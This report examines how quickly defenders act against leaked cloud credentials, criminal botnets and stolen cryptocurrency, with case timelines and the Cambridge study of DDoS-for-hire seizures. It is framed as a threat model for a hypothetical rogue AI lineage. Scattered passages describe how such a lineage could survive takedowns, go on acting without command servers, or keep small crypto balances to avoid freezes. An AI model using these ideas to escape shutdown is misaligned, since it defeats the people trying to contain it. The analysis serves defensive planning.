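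### Two days at the agency that sets deadlines

An organisation with a security team can be slow too. A contractor for CISA, which sets the federal patching deadlines, published dozens of the agency's internal credentials on GitHub, including administrative keys to three AWS servers. The material had been public for almost six months when Krebs on Security (2026), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, alerted CISA on 15 May 2026. GitGuardian had already sent nine automated warnings and received no answer.

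CISA acknowledged Krebs's message quickly but took more than 48 hours to invalidate the AWS keys, a delay it blamed on the complexity of its systems and their connections to partners. Truffle Security reported in *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live* that another credential from the same leak, which allowed changes to all of CISA's code on GitHub, still worked on 20 May. The countermeasure cycle, counted from publication, was about six months, and nearly all of that passed before anyone at CISA had read a warning.

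CISA later stated that nobody had used the credentials outside its own environments. But an outside security consultant had told Krebs on Security in May that he had tested whether the AWS keys were still valid, so CISA's statement cannot be literally true if it covers every login attempt.

Owners can be much faster if they decide in advance that an exposed key should stop working. Truffle Security set up an automatic check that cancelled a leaked GitHub credential 12 seconds after someone uploaded it. The UK Ministry of Justice's *IAM Exposed Credential Detection and Response* guide describes a system that responds to AWS's alert without waiting for an employee to act.

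Clutch released a free tool that disables any key AWS has flagged, but it argues that replacing keys on a schedule is no longer useful. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Clutch Security Uncovers How Attackers Exploit Secrets in Seconds*, intruders used keys that Clutch replaced and leaked again every hour as often as other keys. That shows only that hourly replacement does not prevent the first use. Hourly replacement still limits an intruder to an hour with each key, compared with years for the keys in Truffle's sample. A prepared intruder could do a good deal in that hour, however.

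### Why AWS does not cancel the keys itself

AWS says it wants to reduce the risk to an account without disrupting the systems its owner's business runs on. A leaked key may connect a company's website to its database, and cancelling it without warning could take the site offline. The two days CISA took support this reasoning, since even the owner needed time to work out what depended on the keys.

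Corey Quinn, a consultant on AWS costs, objects that the quarantine leaves an intruder too much freedom. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* notes that he was giving one practitioner's reading of the published policy and did not demonstrate an attack. His objection is stronger for keys that AWS flagged years ago. The email Hercz received in 2023 said that to "prevent suspension" he had to confirm that he had secured the account, so AWS already claims the right to go further than a quarantine. The 112 users with the oldest version of the policy suggest that AWS does not always do so.

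AWS has the billing records and the logs of when each key was last used, so it could treat busy and abandoned accounts differently. For an account that spends three cents a month, the risk of disrupting a business is small. AWS could also deactivate a key without deleting it, so an owner who noticed a mistake could switch the key back on. Even a short outage could be expensive, though, for the few companies in Truffle's sample that spend more than $10,000 a month.

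## How long do botnet takedowns take to prepare, and how long do they last?

Police and technology companies usually watch a botnet or criminal service for months or years before disabling it, and the operators are often back within days or weeks. In the cases described so far, each defender acted alone against one server, domain or key. In a coordinated operation, many defenders act within a few days of each other so that the operators cannot rebuild from what is left.

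### From mapping to arrests

Investigators first have to find the network's servers. Team Cymru's *Inside DanaBot’s Infrastructure* describes this work for DanaBot, malware that its developers rented to other criminals. About 150 command servers were active on a typical day. They passed data from infected machines through a few intermediate servers to a last layer in Russia. The average command server was active for more than a month, yet only a quarter had been flagged by any security product on VirusTotal. Public lists of malicious addresses would therefore have missed most of the network.

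Rented malware is harder to map because each customer may run separate servers. This was the case with Amadey and StealC, two programs that criminals often used together (LeMagIT, *Opération Endgame*). The security company ESET identified 73 separate clusters of StealC activity. IBM and Proofpoint researchers collected as many copies of StealC as they could and extracted the server addresses stored in each (IBM, *StealC you later*, 2026). Microsoft used AI tools on the same case, and one of its lawyers said they cut some analysis from hours or days to minutes (ITPro, *‘This operation marked a shift in strategy’*).

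The next step is to get legal authority. Police can seize servers only in their own country, and companies often need a court order to take over domains. Cloudflare's *Tycoon 2FA Takedown* (2026) describes the operation against Tycoon 2FA, a phishing kit used to take over accounts even when they had a second login step. Cloudflare disabled the parts that ran on its own network, while Microsoft used a civil court case to seize domains from registrars. Police in six European countries also took part. Against Amadey and StealC, Microsoft used a US racketeering law that let it treat two criminal groups as one conspiracy because they shared infrastructure.

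On the day of the takedown, hosts and police disconnect servers, and registries or registrars hand over domains. Defenders often point these domains at their own servers, which is called sinkholing. Infected machines then connect to these servers, so defenders can identify the victims and warn them.

Sinkholing a botnet leaves the malware on the infected machines. After Dutch police took over a botnet of about 17 million devices in May 2026, they had to ask the owners to remove the malware themselves, according to Telepolis' *Ponad 17 mln zainfekowanych urządzeń. Padli łupem policji*. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing the Aftermath* that millions of machines still carried Conficker, one of the largest botnets of its time, years after it was sinkholed. Leftover malware matters less when it needs orders to do harm. Each copy in a rogue AI lineage might be able to decide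 for itself what to do next, in which case cutting its communications would not stop it.

Some operations also remove malware from infected systems. Dutch police removed SocGholish, which spread through fake browser updates, from 14,971 hacked websites in June 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *€41m crypto frozen in operation targeting ‘cybercrime-as-a-service’ networks* (2026).

Arrests come last, if they happen at all. Operation Endgame is a European-led campaign against malware that gives ransomware gangs initial access to victims' systems. It has disrupted 17 malware families since 2024 and produced 47 arrest warrants, according to Presse Augsburg's *Operation Endgame* (2026). A warrant has little immediate effect if the suspect is in a country that will not enforce it. Team Cymru traced much of DanaBot's management to Novosibirsk, Russia.

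### How long the preparation takes

Police seldom publish when they began preparing a takedown. The longest preparation in this report is for Sality, a botnet that at its peak gave its operator access to a million machines. Europol had supported work against it since 2017, and the final action came on 31 August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). Sality's machines communicated directly with each other, so investigators had no central server to shut down. They removed parts of it in different countries during those nine years, so the work had some effect before the final action. The partners held weekly calls only in the last few weeks.

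German investigators began investigating Emotet, malware that installed other criminals' programs, in August 2018 and disabled it 29 months later. The investigation of NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that floods websites with traffic, lasted about 20 months, from November 2023 to July 2025, according to heise's *Comeback of Lumma and NoName057(16)*. Team Cymru began monitoring DanaBot's command servers in late 2024, about six months before the action against them.

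These investigations could probably have ended sooner. Investigators collect evidence for trials, and they sometimes leave servers running to learn more, as they did with some of DanaBot's. They also time takedowns for effect, and usually strike DDoS-for-hire sites, which sell attacks that flood a victim with traffic, just before Christmas. More machines can be infected while investigators wait. Team Cymru puts DanaBot's victims at about 1,000 a day in one place and 1,000 to 3,000 a week in another, so each month of monitoring may have allowed anything from about 4,000 to 30,000 infections.

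Where police do not say when they began preparing a takedown, the botnet's age is the upper limit on preparation time. That age, given in the table, is also the length of the countermeasure cycle.

| Target | Active since | Coordinated action | Countermeasure cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qakbot | 2007 | August 2023 | 16 years |
| DanaBot | 2018 | May 2025 | 7 years |
| Gootloader | 2020 | November 2026 | 6 years |
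| StealC | January 2023 | June 2026 | 3 years 5 months |
| Lumma | 2022 | May 2025 | About 3 years |
| Tycoon 2FA | August 2023 | March 2026 | 2 years 7 months |
| CastleRAT | 2025 | November 2026 | Under 2 years |

All seven had become large or damaging enough for several countries to act together, so they are not typical of criminal networks. Before the takedowns, hosts and registrars were removing individual servers and domains, but none of the seven faced a coordinated operation in its first ten months. A rogue AI lineage might get attention sooner because it would be more alarming, but investigators would still have to map it.

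A second operation against the same target can follow much faster. StealC's operators rebuilt after police acted against it on 24 June 2026, and police acted again 138 days later, on 9 November. US authorities acted again against the DDoS-for-hire sites 142 days after first seizing them in December 2022. In both cases, investigators already knew the target.

### How soon operations come back

Most sources report only the first sign that an operation is active again, and few give the date when it regained its former level. Researchers may notice a return late, which makes the rebound interval look longer than it was. The table below combines police statements, press accounts and measurements by security companies. A dash marks a detail missing from these sources.

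| Target and date of action | Stated preparation | First sign of return | Back at former level | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet, January 2021 | From August 2018 | November 2021, about 10 months | – | Two |
| 48 DDoS-for-hire sites, December 2022 | Weekly monitoring | 25 sites back, median 19 hours; 23 never returned | No | Seven |
| 11 DDoS-for-hire sites, May 2023 | Weekly monitoring | All back, median 42 hours | No | – |
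| Qakbot, August 2023 | – | December 2023, over 3 months | Inactive again by May 2025 | None announced |
| LockBit, February 2024 | – | About a week | – | Two |
| Lumma, 21 May 2025 | – | Early June, about 2 weeks | July 2025 | None announced |
| DanaBot, 19–22 May 2025 | Monitored from late 2024 | November 2025, 6 months | – | Warrants |
| NoName057(16), July 2025 | From November 2023 | Within days | – | Six German warrants |
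| Tycoon 2FA, 4 March 2026 | – | Part never went down | Within days, or not after a month | None announced |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets, March 2026 | – | – | – | – |
| SocGholish, 18 June 2026 | – | – | – | None announced |
| StealC and Amadey, 24 June 2026 | – | StealC rebuilt by November | – | None announced |
| Sality, 31 August 2026 | From 2017 | – | – | – |
| Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC, 9–11 November 2026 | – | – | – | None announced |

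Police disabled Emotet in late January 2021, and researchers saw it spreading again in mid-November, more than nine months later. ITPro's *History tells us ALPHV will likely recover from recent takedown* gives only four months for Emotet's return. It gives three months for Qakbot, a botnet that stole credentials and let ransomware gangs in. Some of the criminals who had worked with Qakbot stayed active while it was down. Researchers at Cisco found them running a ransomware campaign that had begun just before the takedown. Qakbot had stopped operating again by the time Endgame's second phase began in May 2025, according to Spamhaus' *Botnets disrupted worldwide...Operation Endgame is BACK!* (2025).

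Lumma, malware that steals passwords and other data, has the most complete timeline. Microsoft and its partners seized 2,300 domains on 21 May 2025, and the security company Trend Micro recorded an almost complete halt in Lumma's activity. Activity began to rise in early June and returned to its former level in July. SecurityWeek's *Lumma Stealer Malware Returns After Takedown Attempt* reports the developer's claim that police erased data on the main server but could not seize it because it was in a country beyond their reach. The operators then moved many of their domains from Cloudflare to other providers, including Russian ones that may be less willing to help police. In February 2026 the security company Bitdefender reported another surge (Paganini, 2026, *LummaStealer activity spikes post-law enforcement disruption*).

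DanaBot reappeared with rebuilt command servers six months after a takedown. ThaiCERT's *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (2025) describes the rebuilding as quick, which seems inconsistent with a six-month gap. The operators may have worked slowly, worked quietly, or waited for attention to fade.

Two security companies disagree about how far Tycoon 2FA recovered after its takedown. CrowdStrike saw daily campaigns fall to 25% of their usual volume on 4 and 5 March and return to the level of early 2026 within days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Tycoon2FA Phishing Service Resumes Activity Post-Takedown* (2026). It also found that some of the old infrastructure had stayed online throughout, according to Xakep's *Фишинговая платформа Tycoon2FA восстановилась после операции правоохранителей* (2026). A month later, Barracuda found that attacks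 had fallen by 77%, to just over two million a month, according to Kelly's *Tycoon 2FA is down, but not out*. Both counts could be right. Barracuda says rival services and individual criminals still use the kit's code, while the hosting and domain patterns that identify an attack as Tycoon's have declined. If Barracuda counts by those patterns, part of the 77% drop is attacks that still use Tycoon's code but are no longer counted as Tycoon's.

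Police usually announce the size of an operation as a count of servers and domains, but size is a poor guide to how long the effect will last. The counts can also mislead. Europol announced 326 servers and 142 domains for June 2026, and Help Net Security's *Law enforcement hits StealC and Amadey malware networks* (2026) attributes them all to the action against StealC and Amadey. IBM gives 296 servers and 66 domains for those two. The difference is 106 servers and domains combined, the same total that police had announced for SocGholish six days earlier.

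StealC's operators had to rebuild after that action, and part of their new network ran at Virtualine, the bulletproof host with many command servers in Spamhaus' figures. German and Dutch police shut Virtualine down in late October 2026. In November they and their partners took 102 more StealC servers, according to Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026). StealC was active again less than 138 days after the earlier action, but the exact date is not public.

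Several other 2026 operations are too recent or too thinly documented to estimate how long recovery takes. In April, police in 21 countries took down 53 domains of DDoS-for-hire services, made four arrests and sent warnings to more than 75,000 suspected users (The Brussels Times, *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust*, 2026). In September, Microsoft and its partners disrupted EvilTokens, a phishing service that used AI at every stage of an attack (Kapko, *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud*, 2026). In October, Microsoft and its partners acted against a group of Chinese-language phishing kits.

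### The Cambridge study of DDoS-for-hire sites

Press reports that a botnet has returned usually rest on one company's observations. Vu and colleagues, mostly at British universities, measured the effects of a takedown much more thoroughly. They studied booters, which are DDoS-for-hire sites with subscriptions starting at a few dollars.

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time. British and American police arrested seven people. On 5 May 2023 US authorities seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had come back after the first wave. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) also set up fake booters, which let visitors register and then warned them that they were breaking the law.

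Some of the researchers had helped police prepare by testing and ranking the booters. Over two years they visited 207 booters every Monday to record how many attacks each one claimed. Police redirected the seized domains to a page that the researchers hosted, which logged 20.7 million requests. The researchers used estimates from the analytics company Similarweb for visits before the seizures and visits to the sites that returned. Those estimates closely tracked their own counts. They also had 47 million attack records from two networks of decoy machines, Hopscotch and AmpPot, and from alerts from customers of the security company Netscout. They read 1,704 forum posts and collected 34,438 messages from the booters' Telegram channels.

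Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 returned, and those 25 took a median of 19 hours and a mean of 66. Most used a new domain that closely resembled the old one. A survival curve counts all 48, so its median is the time the 24th site took to return, and only one of the 25 took longer. All 11 booters in the second wave returned, after a median of 42 hours. Most of them were run by operators who had already refused to give up once, so their return does not show that the second wave was badly run.

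The median time operators took to get a working site after registering a new domain also fell, from eight hours in the first wave to two in the second. They spent the rest of the delay noticing the seizure, deciding what to do and, in some cases, waiting to see whether more police action would follow.

Few customers followed the returning sites. The seized domains had received 20,000–25,000 visits a day, and the replacements settled at about 5,000. Vu and colleagues put the loss at 80–90%, although these rounded figures imply 75–80%. The second wave cut visits to the replacements by a further 70% for two weeks.

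Changes in the number of attacks are harder to attribute to a takedown, because the number also varies with the season. The researchers used a negative binomial regression, a model for counts that vary widely, to predict each week's attacks from the long-term trend, the time of year and whether a takedown was in effect. A takedown coefficient of *β* means that the number of attacks was *e*^*β* times what it would otherwise have been. For the first wave in the Hopscotch data, *β* is −0.499, and *e*^−0.499 is 0.61, a fall of 39%. The table converts the other published coefficients in the same way. Its last column gives the effect of Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown.

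| Data | First wave | 95% interval | Second wave | Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | −39% | −62% to −3% | +27% | −37% |
| AmpPot decoys | −43% | −63% to −13% | −33% | +24% |
| Netscout alerts, UDP attacks | −16% | −26% to −4% | +3% | −18% |
| Booters' own counts | −13% | −20% to −5% | 0% | −9% |

Booters mostly exploit the internet protocol UDP. Netscout's data showed no significant change in attacks using TCP, the other main protocol, which suggests that the takedown affected booters in particular. The first-wave falls are statistically significant in all four datasets, and Vu and colleagues summarise them as 20–40%. The effect lasted at most about six weeks, after which attacks in some of the data exceeded their earlier level. None of the second-wave changes is significant. The AmpPot estimate of −33% is too uncertain to rule out a real effect, but the steadier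 Netscout data and the booters' own counts show almost no change.

Even the first-wave figures are probably too high. In two of the four datasets, attacks fell by about as much at Christmas 2021, when there were no seizures. Vu and colleagues accept that their estimate is an upper limit because it includes the effects of both the takedown and the holiday. They also chose the start and end of the effect partly by testing which dates fitted best, and this tends to favour finding an effect.

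The number of attacks recovered, even though the sites that came back did not. Two booters that accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks survived both waves, and smaller new ones made up the rest. About a quarter of visitors to the seized sites tried more than one of them, so many customers already knew of other booters.

Attack volumes also recovered within weeks after the FBI seized 15 booter domains in December 2018. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that one of those booters moved to a domain registered six months before the seizure. Three days after the seizure, the new domain was among the million most visited sites. APNIC's summary of that study, *DDoS hide and seek* (2020), concludes that seizing the websites did not help victims, because the machines that amplified the attacks stayed online.

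### What makes a takedown last

By 2013, the Kelihos, Citadel and Zeus botnets had each come back after attempts to shut them down (Lemos 2013, *Botnets Keep Springing Back to Life After Takedowns, Damballa CTO Says*). Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues (2013) argued in *Beheading Hydras* that companies were disrupting command servers in a mostly ad hoc way. They analysed 45 active botnets and found that some takedowns had worked while others had no significant long-term effect, according to The Register (2013). Botnets with a second way of receiving orders were far more resilient, so a takedown that misses the backup channel may achieve little. The recent Tycoon 2FA takedown was also incomplete, and part of the service stayed online.

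CrowdStrike offers a different explanation for Tycoon 2FA's recovery, saying that operators rebuild easily unless police arrest them or physically seize their servers. The first wave of booter seizures fits this explanation, since it came with arrests and almost half of the sites never returned. LockBit and Qakbot fit it less well. Police arrested two people in the LockBit case, but the ransomware group was back after a week. They announced no arrests over Qakbot, which was gone for three months. Arrests probably help much more when they remove people who can rebuild the system than when they catch a customer or a junior member. The table has too few cases, and the targets differ in too many ways, to separate the effect of arrests from other factors.

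Reducing demand for DDoS attacks may have a longer-lasting effect than removing the supply. Vu and colleagues note that the NCA spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements between December 2017 and June 2018, warning British users that DDoS attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while those on other countries continued to rise. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

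### Are takedowns worth the effort?

heise's headline on Lumma and NoName057(16) called the operations a "failed" bust. If the purpose is to end a criminal service for good, this is a fair verdict on most of the table. Qakbot and 23 booters are the clearest successes, and Qakbot stopped only after it had first come back.

Supporters of takedowns argue that they are useful even when their effects are temporary. CrowdStrike says temporary disruption can frustrate and slow operators, and Europol says takedowns increase "friction". An executive at the security company Rubrik told ITPro that rebuilding takes time and money that criminals would otherwise spend on crime. All three have an interest in the answer, since Europol coordinates such operations and the companies sell security services, and none of them estimates how much time or money operators lose.

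In the Cambridge data, attacks in the Hopscotch records fell from about 45,000 a week to 25,000, or up to 120,000 fewer attacks over six weeks. Messages on the seized booters' Telegram channels fell from about 1,000 a week to 300 over two months. Two operators announced that they were giving up, and advertised their domains and source code or looked for freelance work. On the main hacking forum, the belief that booters were legal had largely disappeared over the previous five years. *Taking Down Booters*, the Cambridge researchers' summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, adds that customers are less likely to use the next site if they suspect it is a police trap.

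These figures overstate the benefit to victims if other criminals fill the gap. Barracuda saw rival kits such as Mamba 2FA and EvilProxy expand after the action against Tycoon 2FA. After the 2022 booter seizures, the largest remaining booters did not absorb the seized ones' customers, but total attacks still recovered.

Delay is the most reliable benefit of a takedown. Two weeks without Lumma, three months without Qakbot and ten months without Emotet gave potential victims time to patch and change passwords. But the nine booter sites seized in both waves returned after a median of 27 hours, and a site that returned that quickly was online for over 99% of the 142 days between the seizures.

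Fear of prison and distrust affect only people, so an arrest warrant could not frighten a rogue AI lineage as it can a booter operator. A takedown would still deprive the lineage of its servers and domains, and replacing them would take time. A lineage that sold a service to criminals would be more exposed, because its customers could lose confidence in it.

Light Blue Touchpaper proposes repeating takedowns, "wave after wave", because their effects are short-lived. The intervals between waves have so far been about four and a half months for both the booters and StealC. Of those in the table that returned, only Emotet and DanaBot took longer to do so.

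## How quickly can illicit cryptocurrency be frozen?

How quickly illicit cryptocurrency can be frozen depends largely on which currency the thief holds and whether a company will act before a court or the police tell it to. When thieves robbed the exchange Binance in October 2026, the companies that issue dollar-backed tokens began freezing the stolen money about an hour later and eventually froze a little under half of it. In April, after a theft from the exchange Drift, the issuer of the token the thieves were using froze nothing while they moved about $230 million over six to eight hours.

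A rogue AI lineage would struggle to pass a bank's identity checks, so it would probably keep its money in cryptocurrency. If that money were frozen, the lineage's servers would keep running until the next bill was due.

### Who can freeze what

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Each balance belongs to an address, and anyone who has the address's private key can spend the balance. No company can block a transfer of bitcoin, or of ether, the main currency of the Ethereum blockchain. In Financial Express' *Binance hack*, a lawyer at the analysis firm ChainArgos says there are only two ways to stop stolen bitcoin or ether. Either the police get hold of the private keys, or the thief moves the coins to a broker or exchange that can freeze them and agrees to do so.

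A stablecoin is a token that a company issues on a blockchain and promises to redeem, usually for a dollar. The largest are Tether's USDT, with $185 billion in circulation in April 2026, and Circle's USDC, with $78 billion (Kubinec, 2026, *Tether extends $127.5 million in funding to crypto platform Drift*). Both issuers can blacklist any address, which freezes their tokens there. A bank controls only the cash it holds, whereas an issuer can freeze its tokens wherever they are (Pape, 2026, *Circle won't freeze stolen crypto. Tether will. Now what?*).

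Exchanges hold their customers' coins, so they can freeze a customer's balance in any currency, including bitcoin, but they can't freeze coins held elsewhere. Published timings mostly cover issuers, because an issuer's freeze appears on the public blockchain, while an exchange records a freeze only in its own accounts.

A government can put an address on a sanctions list. Firms under its jurisdiction must then refuse to deal with that address, but the blockchain will still process the address's transfers.

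Some newer networks have a committee that can intervene in an emergency, such as Arbitrum's Security Council. After the Binance theft, the council froze 8,426 ether, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets*. The thieves still held more than 420,000 ether.

### How much Tether and Circle have frozen

*Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025*, by the cryptocurrency-tracing company AMLBot, compares the two issuers using blockchain records. AMLBot counted blacklisted addresses on Ethereum and on Tron, another blockchain where USDT circulates widely, and added up their balances on 7 October 2025.

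| | Tether (USDT) | Circle (USDC) |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklisted addresses | 7,268 | 372 |
| Value frozen | $3.29 billion | $109 million |
| Mean per address | about $453,000 | about $293,000 |

AMLBot presents these as totals for 2023 to 2025, but they probably include earlier freezes, because *Circle Unfreezes One Blacklisted Crypto Wallet Following Backlash* (Frances, 2026) gives almost the same figures for Circle as totals since USDC was launched. However, AMLBot's totals also appear to leave out frozen USDT that Tether has since destroyed, and they don't cover Solana, a blockchain where USDC is much more common than USDT.

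Tether has frozen about 30 times as much value as Circle, across about 20 times as many addresses, though AMLBot writes that both ratios are about 30. Tether's currency is more than twice the size of Circle's, and AMLBot's earlier research found that criminals use it more, so Tether has more to freeze. Differences in policy probably explain much of the remaining gap.

Tether's freezes have become more frequent. *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* (2026), a guide by the British law firm EMM Legal, reports 4,858 addresses blacklisted (about 13 a day) and more than $2.24 billion frozen in the previous 12 months.

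These averages suggest that investigators concentrate on large sums, although a few very large balances may raise the mean well above the typical amount. A lineage that kept a few thousand dollars for server bills would have a good chance of escaping notice, unless it had stolen the money from someone who reported the theft.

### The delay inside a Tether freeze

Several people at Tether must approve each blacklisting. The request can appear on the blockchain before the last of them has signed, which gives the owner time to move the money. In one example this gap lasted 44 minutes. AMLBot estimates that owners have moved about $78 million during such gaps since 2017. That equals roughly 2% of the money Tether has frozen, so the gaps have had little effect on the total, though they matter a great deal in individual cases.

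Tether confirmed the delay but said that requiring several approvals prevents anyone from freezing funds alone, which protects a system worth more than $100 billion. It also said it had frozen or reissued more than $2.7 billion. Requiring several approvals is sound, since a single dishonest employee could otherwise lock up a company's money, but that doesn't mean collecting the signatures has to take 44 minutes.

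The gap is also only the last step of the countermeasure cycle, since someone must first notice the crime and trace the money.

### Bybit, February 2025

Thieves working for North Korea took $1.4–1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, nearly all of it in ether. Within 24 hours, Tether used information from Bybit and independent investigators to freeze 181,000 USDT linked to the theft. According to Pape, the freeze came four days before the FBI publicly blamed North Korea.

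Baird reports in *Circle’s slow response to freeze Bybit hack funds fuels ‘bad actor’ accusations* that ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator of cryptocurrency crime, claimed Circle took more than 24 hours to blacklist one of the Bybit thieves' addresses, while Tether took only hours. Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, called ZachXBT's claims "not accurate at all".

Faster freezing would have made little difference to Bybit, because almost all of the stolen money was in a currency with no issuer to freeze it. Tether froze about one dollar in every 8,000 stolen. The thieves laundered more than $400 million, over a quarter of the total, in about a week, and security researchers expected Bybit to recover less than 1%.

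### Drift, April 2026

The thieves who attacked Drift on 1 April had spent months winning its staff's trust. They then took about $280 million in less than 12 minutes, according to a lawsuit a Drift user has brought against Circle. They exchanged the stolen assets for USDC and used Circle's own transfer service to send about $230 million from Solana to Ethereum, where they exchanged it for ether.

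The lawsuit alleges that these transfers took about eight hours. ZachXBT said Circle had six hours to act, according to The Block's *Drift says $280M exploit tied to 'sophisticated' admin takeover*. Drift announced publicly that it was under attack, and the lawsuit alleges that Drift also contacted Circle directly. When Pape asked Circle whether it had known about the theft at the time, Circle said it would not comment on ongoing litigation.

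Unlike the Bybit thieves, these held a currency that its issuer could have frozen at any time during the transfers. Circle acted within 73 minutes of the start of the Binance theft later that year. If it had been as quick in April, and if the money had moved at a steady rate, the thieves would have transferred only $35–47 million. They might have changed their plans after a first freeze, so the amount saved is uncertain, but it would probably have been large.

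### Binance, October 2026

The theft from Binance on 29 October is the best-documented case of a fast response. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* (2026), the first withdrawal was at 4:05 p.m. New York time and the main phase lasted about 20 minutes. Binance staff became alarmed at about 4:20, according to Yaffe-Bellany's *How Binance's $6.3 billion hack went down across the world* (2026).

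The Straits Times' *Over sleepless nights, Binance fought to contain hack* reports that Taylor Monahan, a researcher at the non-profit security group SEAL, contacted Tether at 4:38 after another investigator mentioned strange transactions at Binance in a group chat. Tether and Circle began freezing funds less than 30 minutes later, before Binance publicly acknowledged a "potential security issue" at 5:15. At 5:18 Allaire announced that Circle had frozen more than $800 million.

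The countermeasure cycle lasted about an hour, and half of that passed before anyone warned Tether. Few thefts would get such a quick response. This one was the largest in cryptocurrency history, and specialists were already watching the transactions when it began.

The analysis firm TRM Labs put the loss at $6.36 billion and the amount frozen at about $2.7 billion, or 42%. Binance put the amount frozen at about $3 billion, which would be 47% of that loss. The Block's *Binance* (2026), a generally favourable account of the exchange's response, rounds this to half.

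Even an instant freeze could not have stopped much more of the money. A court filing reported in *Stablecoins* (2026), a German market report, lists $2.50 billion in USDT, $826 million in USDC and $132 million in other stablecoins. These made up about 54% of the loss, and the rest was in bitcoin and other currencies, most of which no issuer can freeze. Tether froze about $1.57 billion, or 63% of the USDT. The $800 million that Circle froze would be nearly all of the USDC. However, *DOJ Seeks Forfeiture of $1.1B in USDC Tied to Binance Hack* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department is seeking forfeiture of more than $1.1 billion in USDC, so either the filing is incomplete or Circle froze more later.

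| | Bybit, February 2025 | Drift, April 2026 | Binance, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount taken | $1.4–1.5 billion | About $280 million | $6.3–6.4 billion |
| Time to take it | – | Under 12 minutes | About 20 minutes |
| Known speed of onward movement | Over $400 million in a week | About $230 million in 6–8 hours | – |
| Tether's first freeze | Within 24 hours | – | About an hour |
| Circle's first freeze | Over 24 hours, disputed by Circle | None during the transfers | Within 73 minutes |
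| Share frozen | About 0.01% by Tether | None by Circle during the transfers | 42–47% |

Three thefts are too few to establish a typical share, and all three were large enough to make headlines. They do show how much the thief's choice of currency matters, since the issuers' response to the Binance theft would have saved Bybit almost nothing.

A freeze also doesn't return the money. Tether can destroy frozen tokens and issue new ones to the victim, but Circle has no such procedure and keeps the tokens frozen until it receives legal approval to release them. In the Binance case, a court in Abu Dhabi ordered 18 firms, including Circle, to maintain their existing freezes. News of the order came on 18 November, 20 days after the theft. The court set a hearing for 1 December on whether the firms must hand the frozen assets to Binance.

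### How long sanctions take

A sanctions listing can take weeks, as an early case shows. On 23 March 2022, thieves took roughly $600 million from Ronin, a network built for an online game. Its operators noticed six days later, and the US Treasury added the thieves' address to its sanctions list on 14 April, 22 days after the theft and 16 days after its discovery. Thieves working at the pace of those who robbed Bybit could launder more than $1.2 billion in 22 days.

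In August 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where ether came from and that North Korean hackers had used. Allaire wrote the next day that Circle had complied. Tether waited for a specific instruction and was still defending that decision weeks later, according to Pape. Circle was faster than Tether when the legal position was clear, which suggests that its slowness in other cases comes from policy rather than technical difficulty.

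In December 2023, Tether began freezing addresses on the US sanctions list as a standing policy. In April 2026 it froze $344 million in USDT in coordination with US authorities, and the Treasury publicly linked the money to Iran the following day. When officials approach an issuer privately in this way, measuring response time by the date of the public announcement makes the freeze look slower than it was.

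TRM Labs found that nearly 95% of the money flowing to sanctioned entities and jurisdictions in 2025 was in stablecoins, mostly USDT and a Russian token. Tether, which issues USDT, can freeze only the addresses that somebody has identified, and a Russian issuer has little reason to follow American sanctions.

### Should an issuer wait for a legal order?

After the Drift theft, Circle defended its inaction on principle. Its strategy chief, Dante Disparte, wrote in *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026) that Circle freezes funds only when "legally compelled by an appropriate authority, through lawful process", and argued that this rule protects every USDC holder from arbitrary or politically motivated interference. According to PYMNTS's *Circle CEO Defends Company's Response to Stablecoin Hacks* (2026), Allaire told reporters that Circle could act at the direction of law enforcement or the courts,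 and he called private discretion over customers' funds a "moral quandary".

Others have made the same case. Omid Malekan, who teaches at Columbia Business School, argued that issuers who freeze more than the law requires would recreate the financial censorship that cryptocurrency was meant to escape. The Defiant quotes Lorenzo Valente of the investment firm ARK Invest asking why an issuer should stop the Drift thieves but not other suspicious addresses. Valente conceded that the stolen money would probably help pay for North Korean weapons.

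Critics reply that Circle already has the discretion it says it lacks. Its user terms allow it to block addresses "in its sole discretion" if it believes they are tied to illegal activity. Tether's terms are similarly broad, and Tether uses them. Later in April, it froze 3.29 million USDT stolen from the service Rhea Finance on the day the thief moved the money, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto censorship resistance is questioned as major fight breaks out* (2026).

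Tether has a commercial interest in this comparison. It provided $127.5 million in loans and grants to help Drift recover, and Drift said it would use USDT instead of USDC when it reopened.

Freezes sometimes catch innocent people, even when they follow legal process. On 23 March 2026, nine days before the Drift theft, Circle froze 16 addresses in connection with a sealed US civil case. ZachXBT found no apparent transactions linking them, and they seemed to belong to ordinary exchanges, casinos and currency platforms. Circle unfroze one within days. Circle's policy allows this kind of freeze, but this one still appears to have been too broad.

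How often Tether freezes funds by mistake is unknown. EMM Legal, which represents people whose funds Tether has frozen, says that Tether has unblocked only 3.6% of the addresses it blacklisted. This could mean that Tether makes few mistakes or that its mistakes are hard to reverse. EMM Legal also warns that a legitimate business can lose access to its money after receiving USDT from a tainted address. Mistakes matter because Tether destroyed more than half of the USDT it froze in 2025. A Texas firm is suing over $44.7 million that Tether froze at the request of the Bulgarian police, claiming that the freeze bypassed the proper legal procedure.

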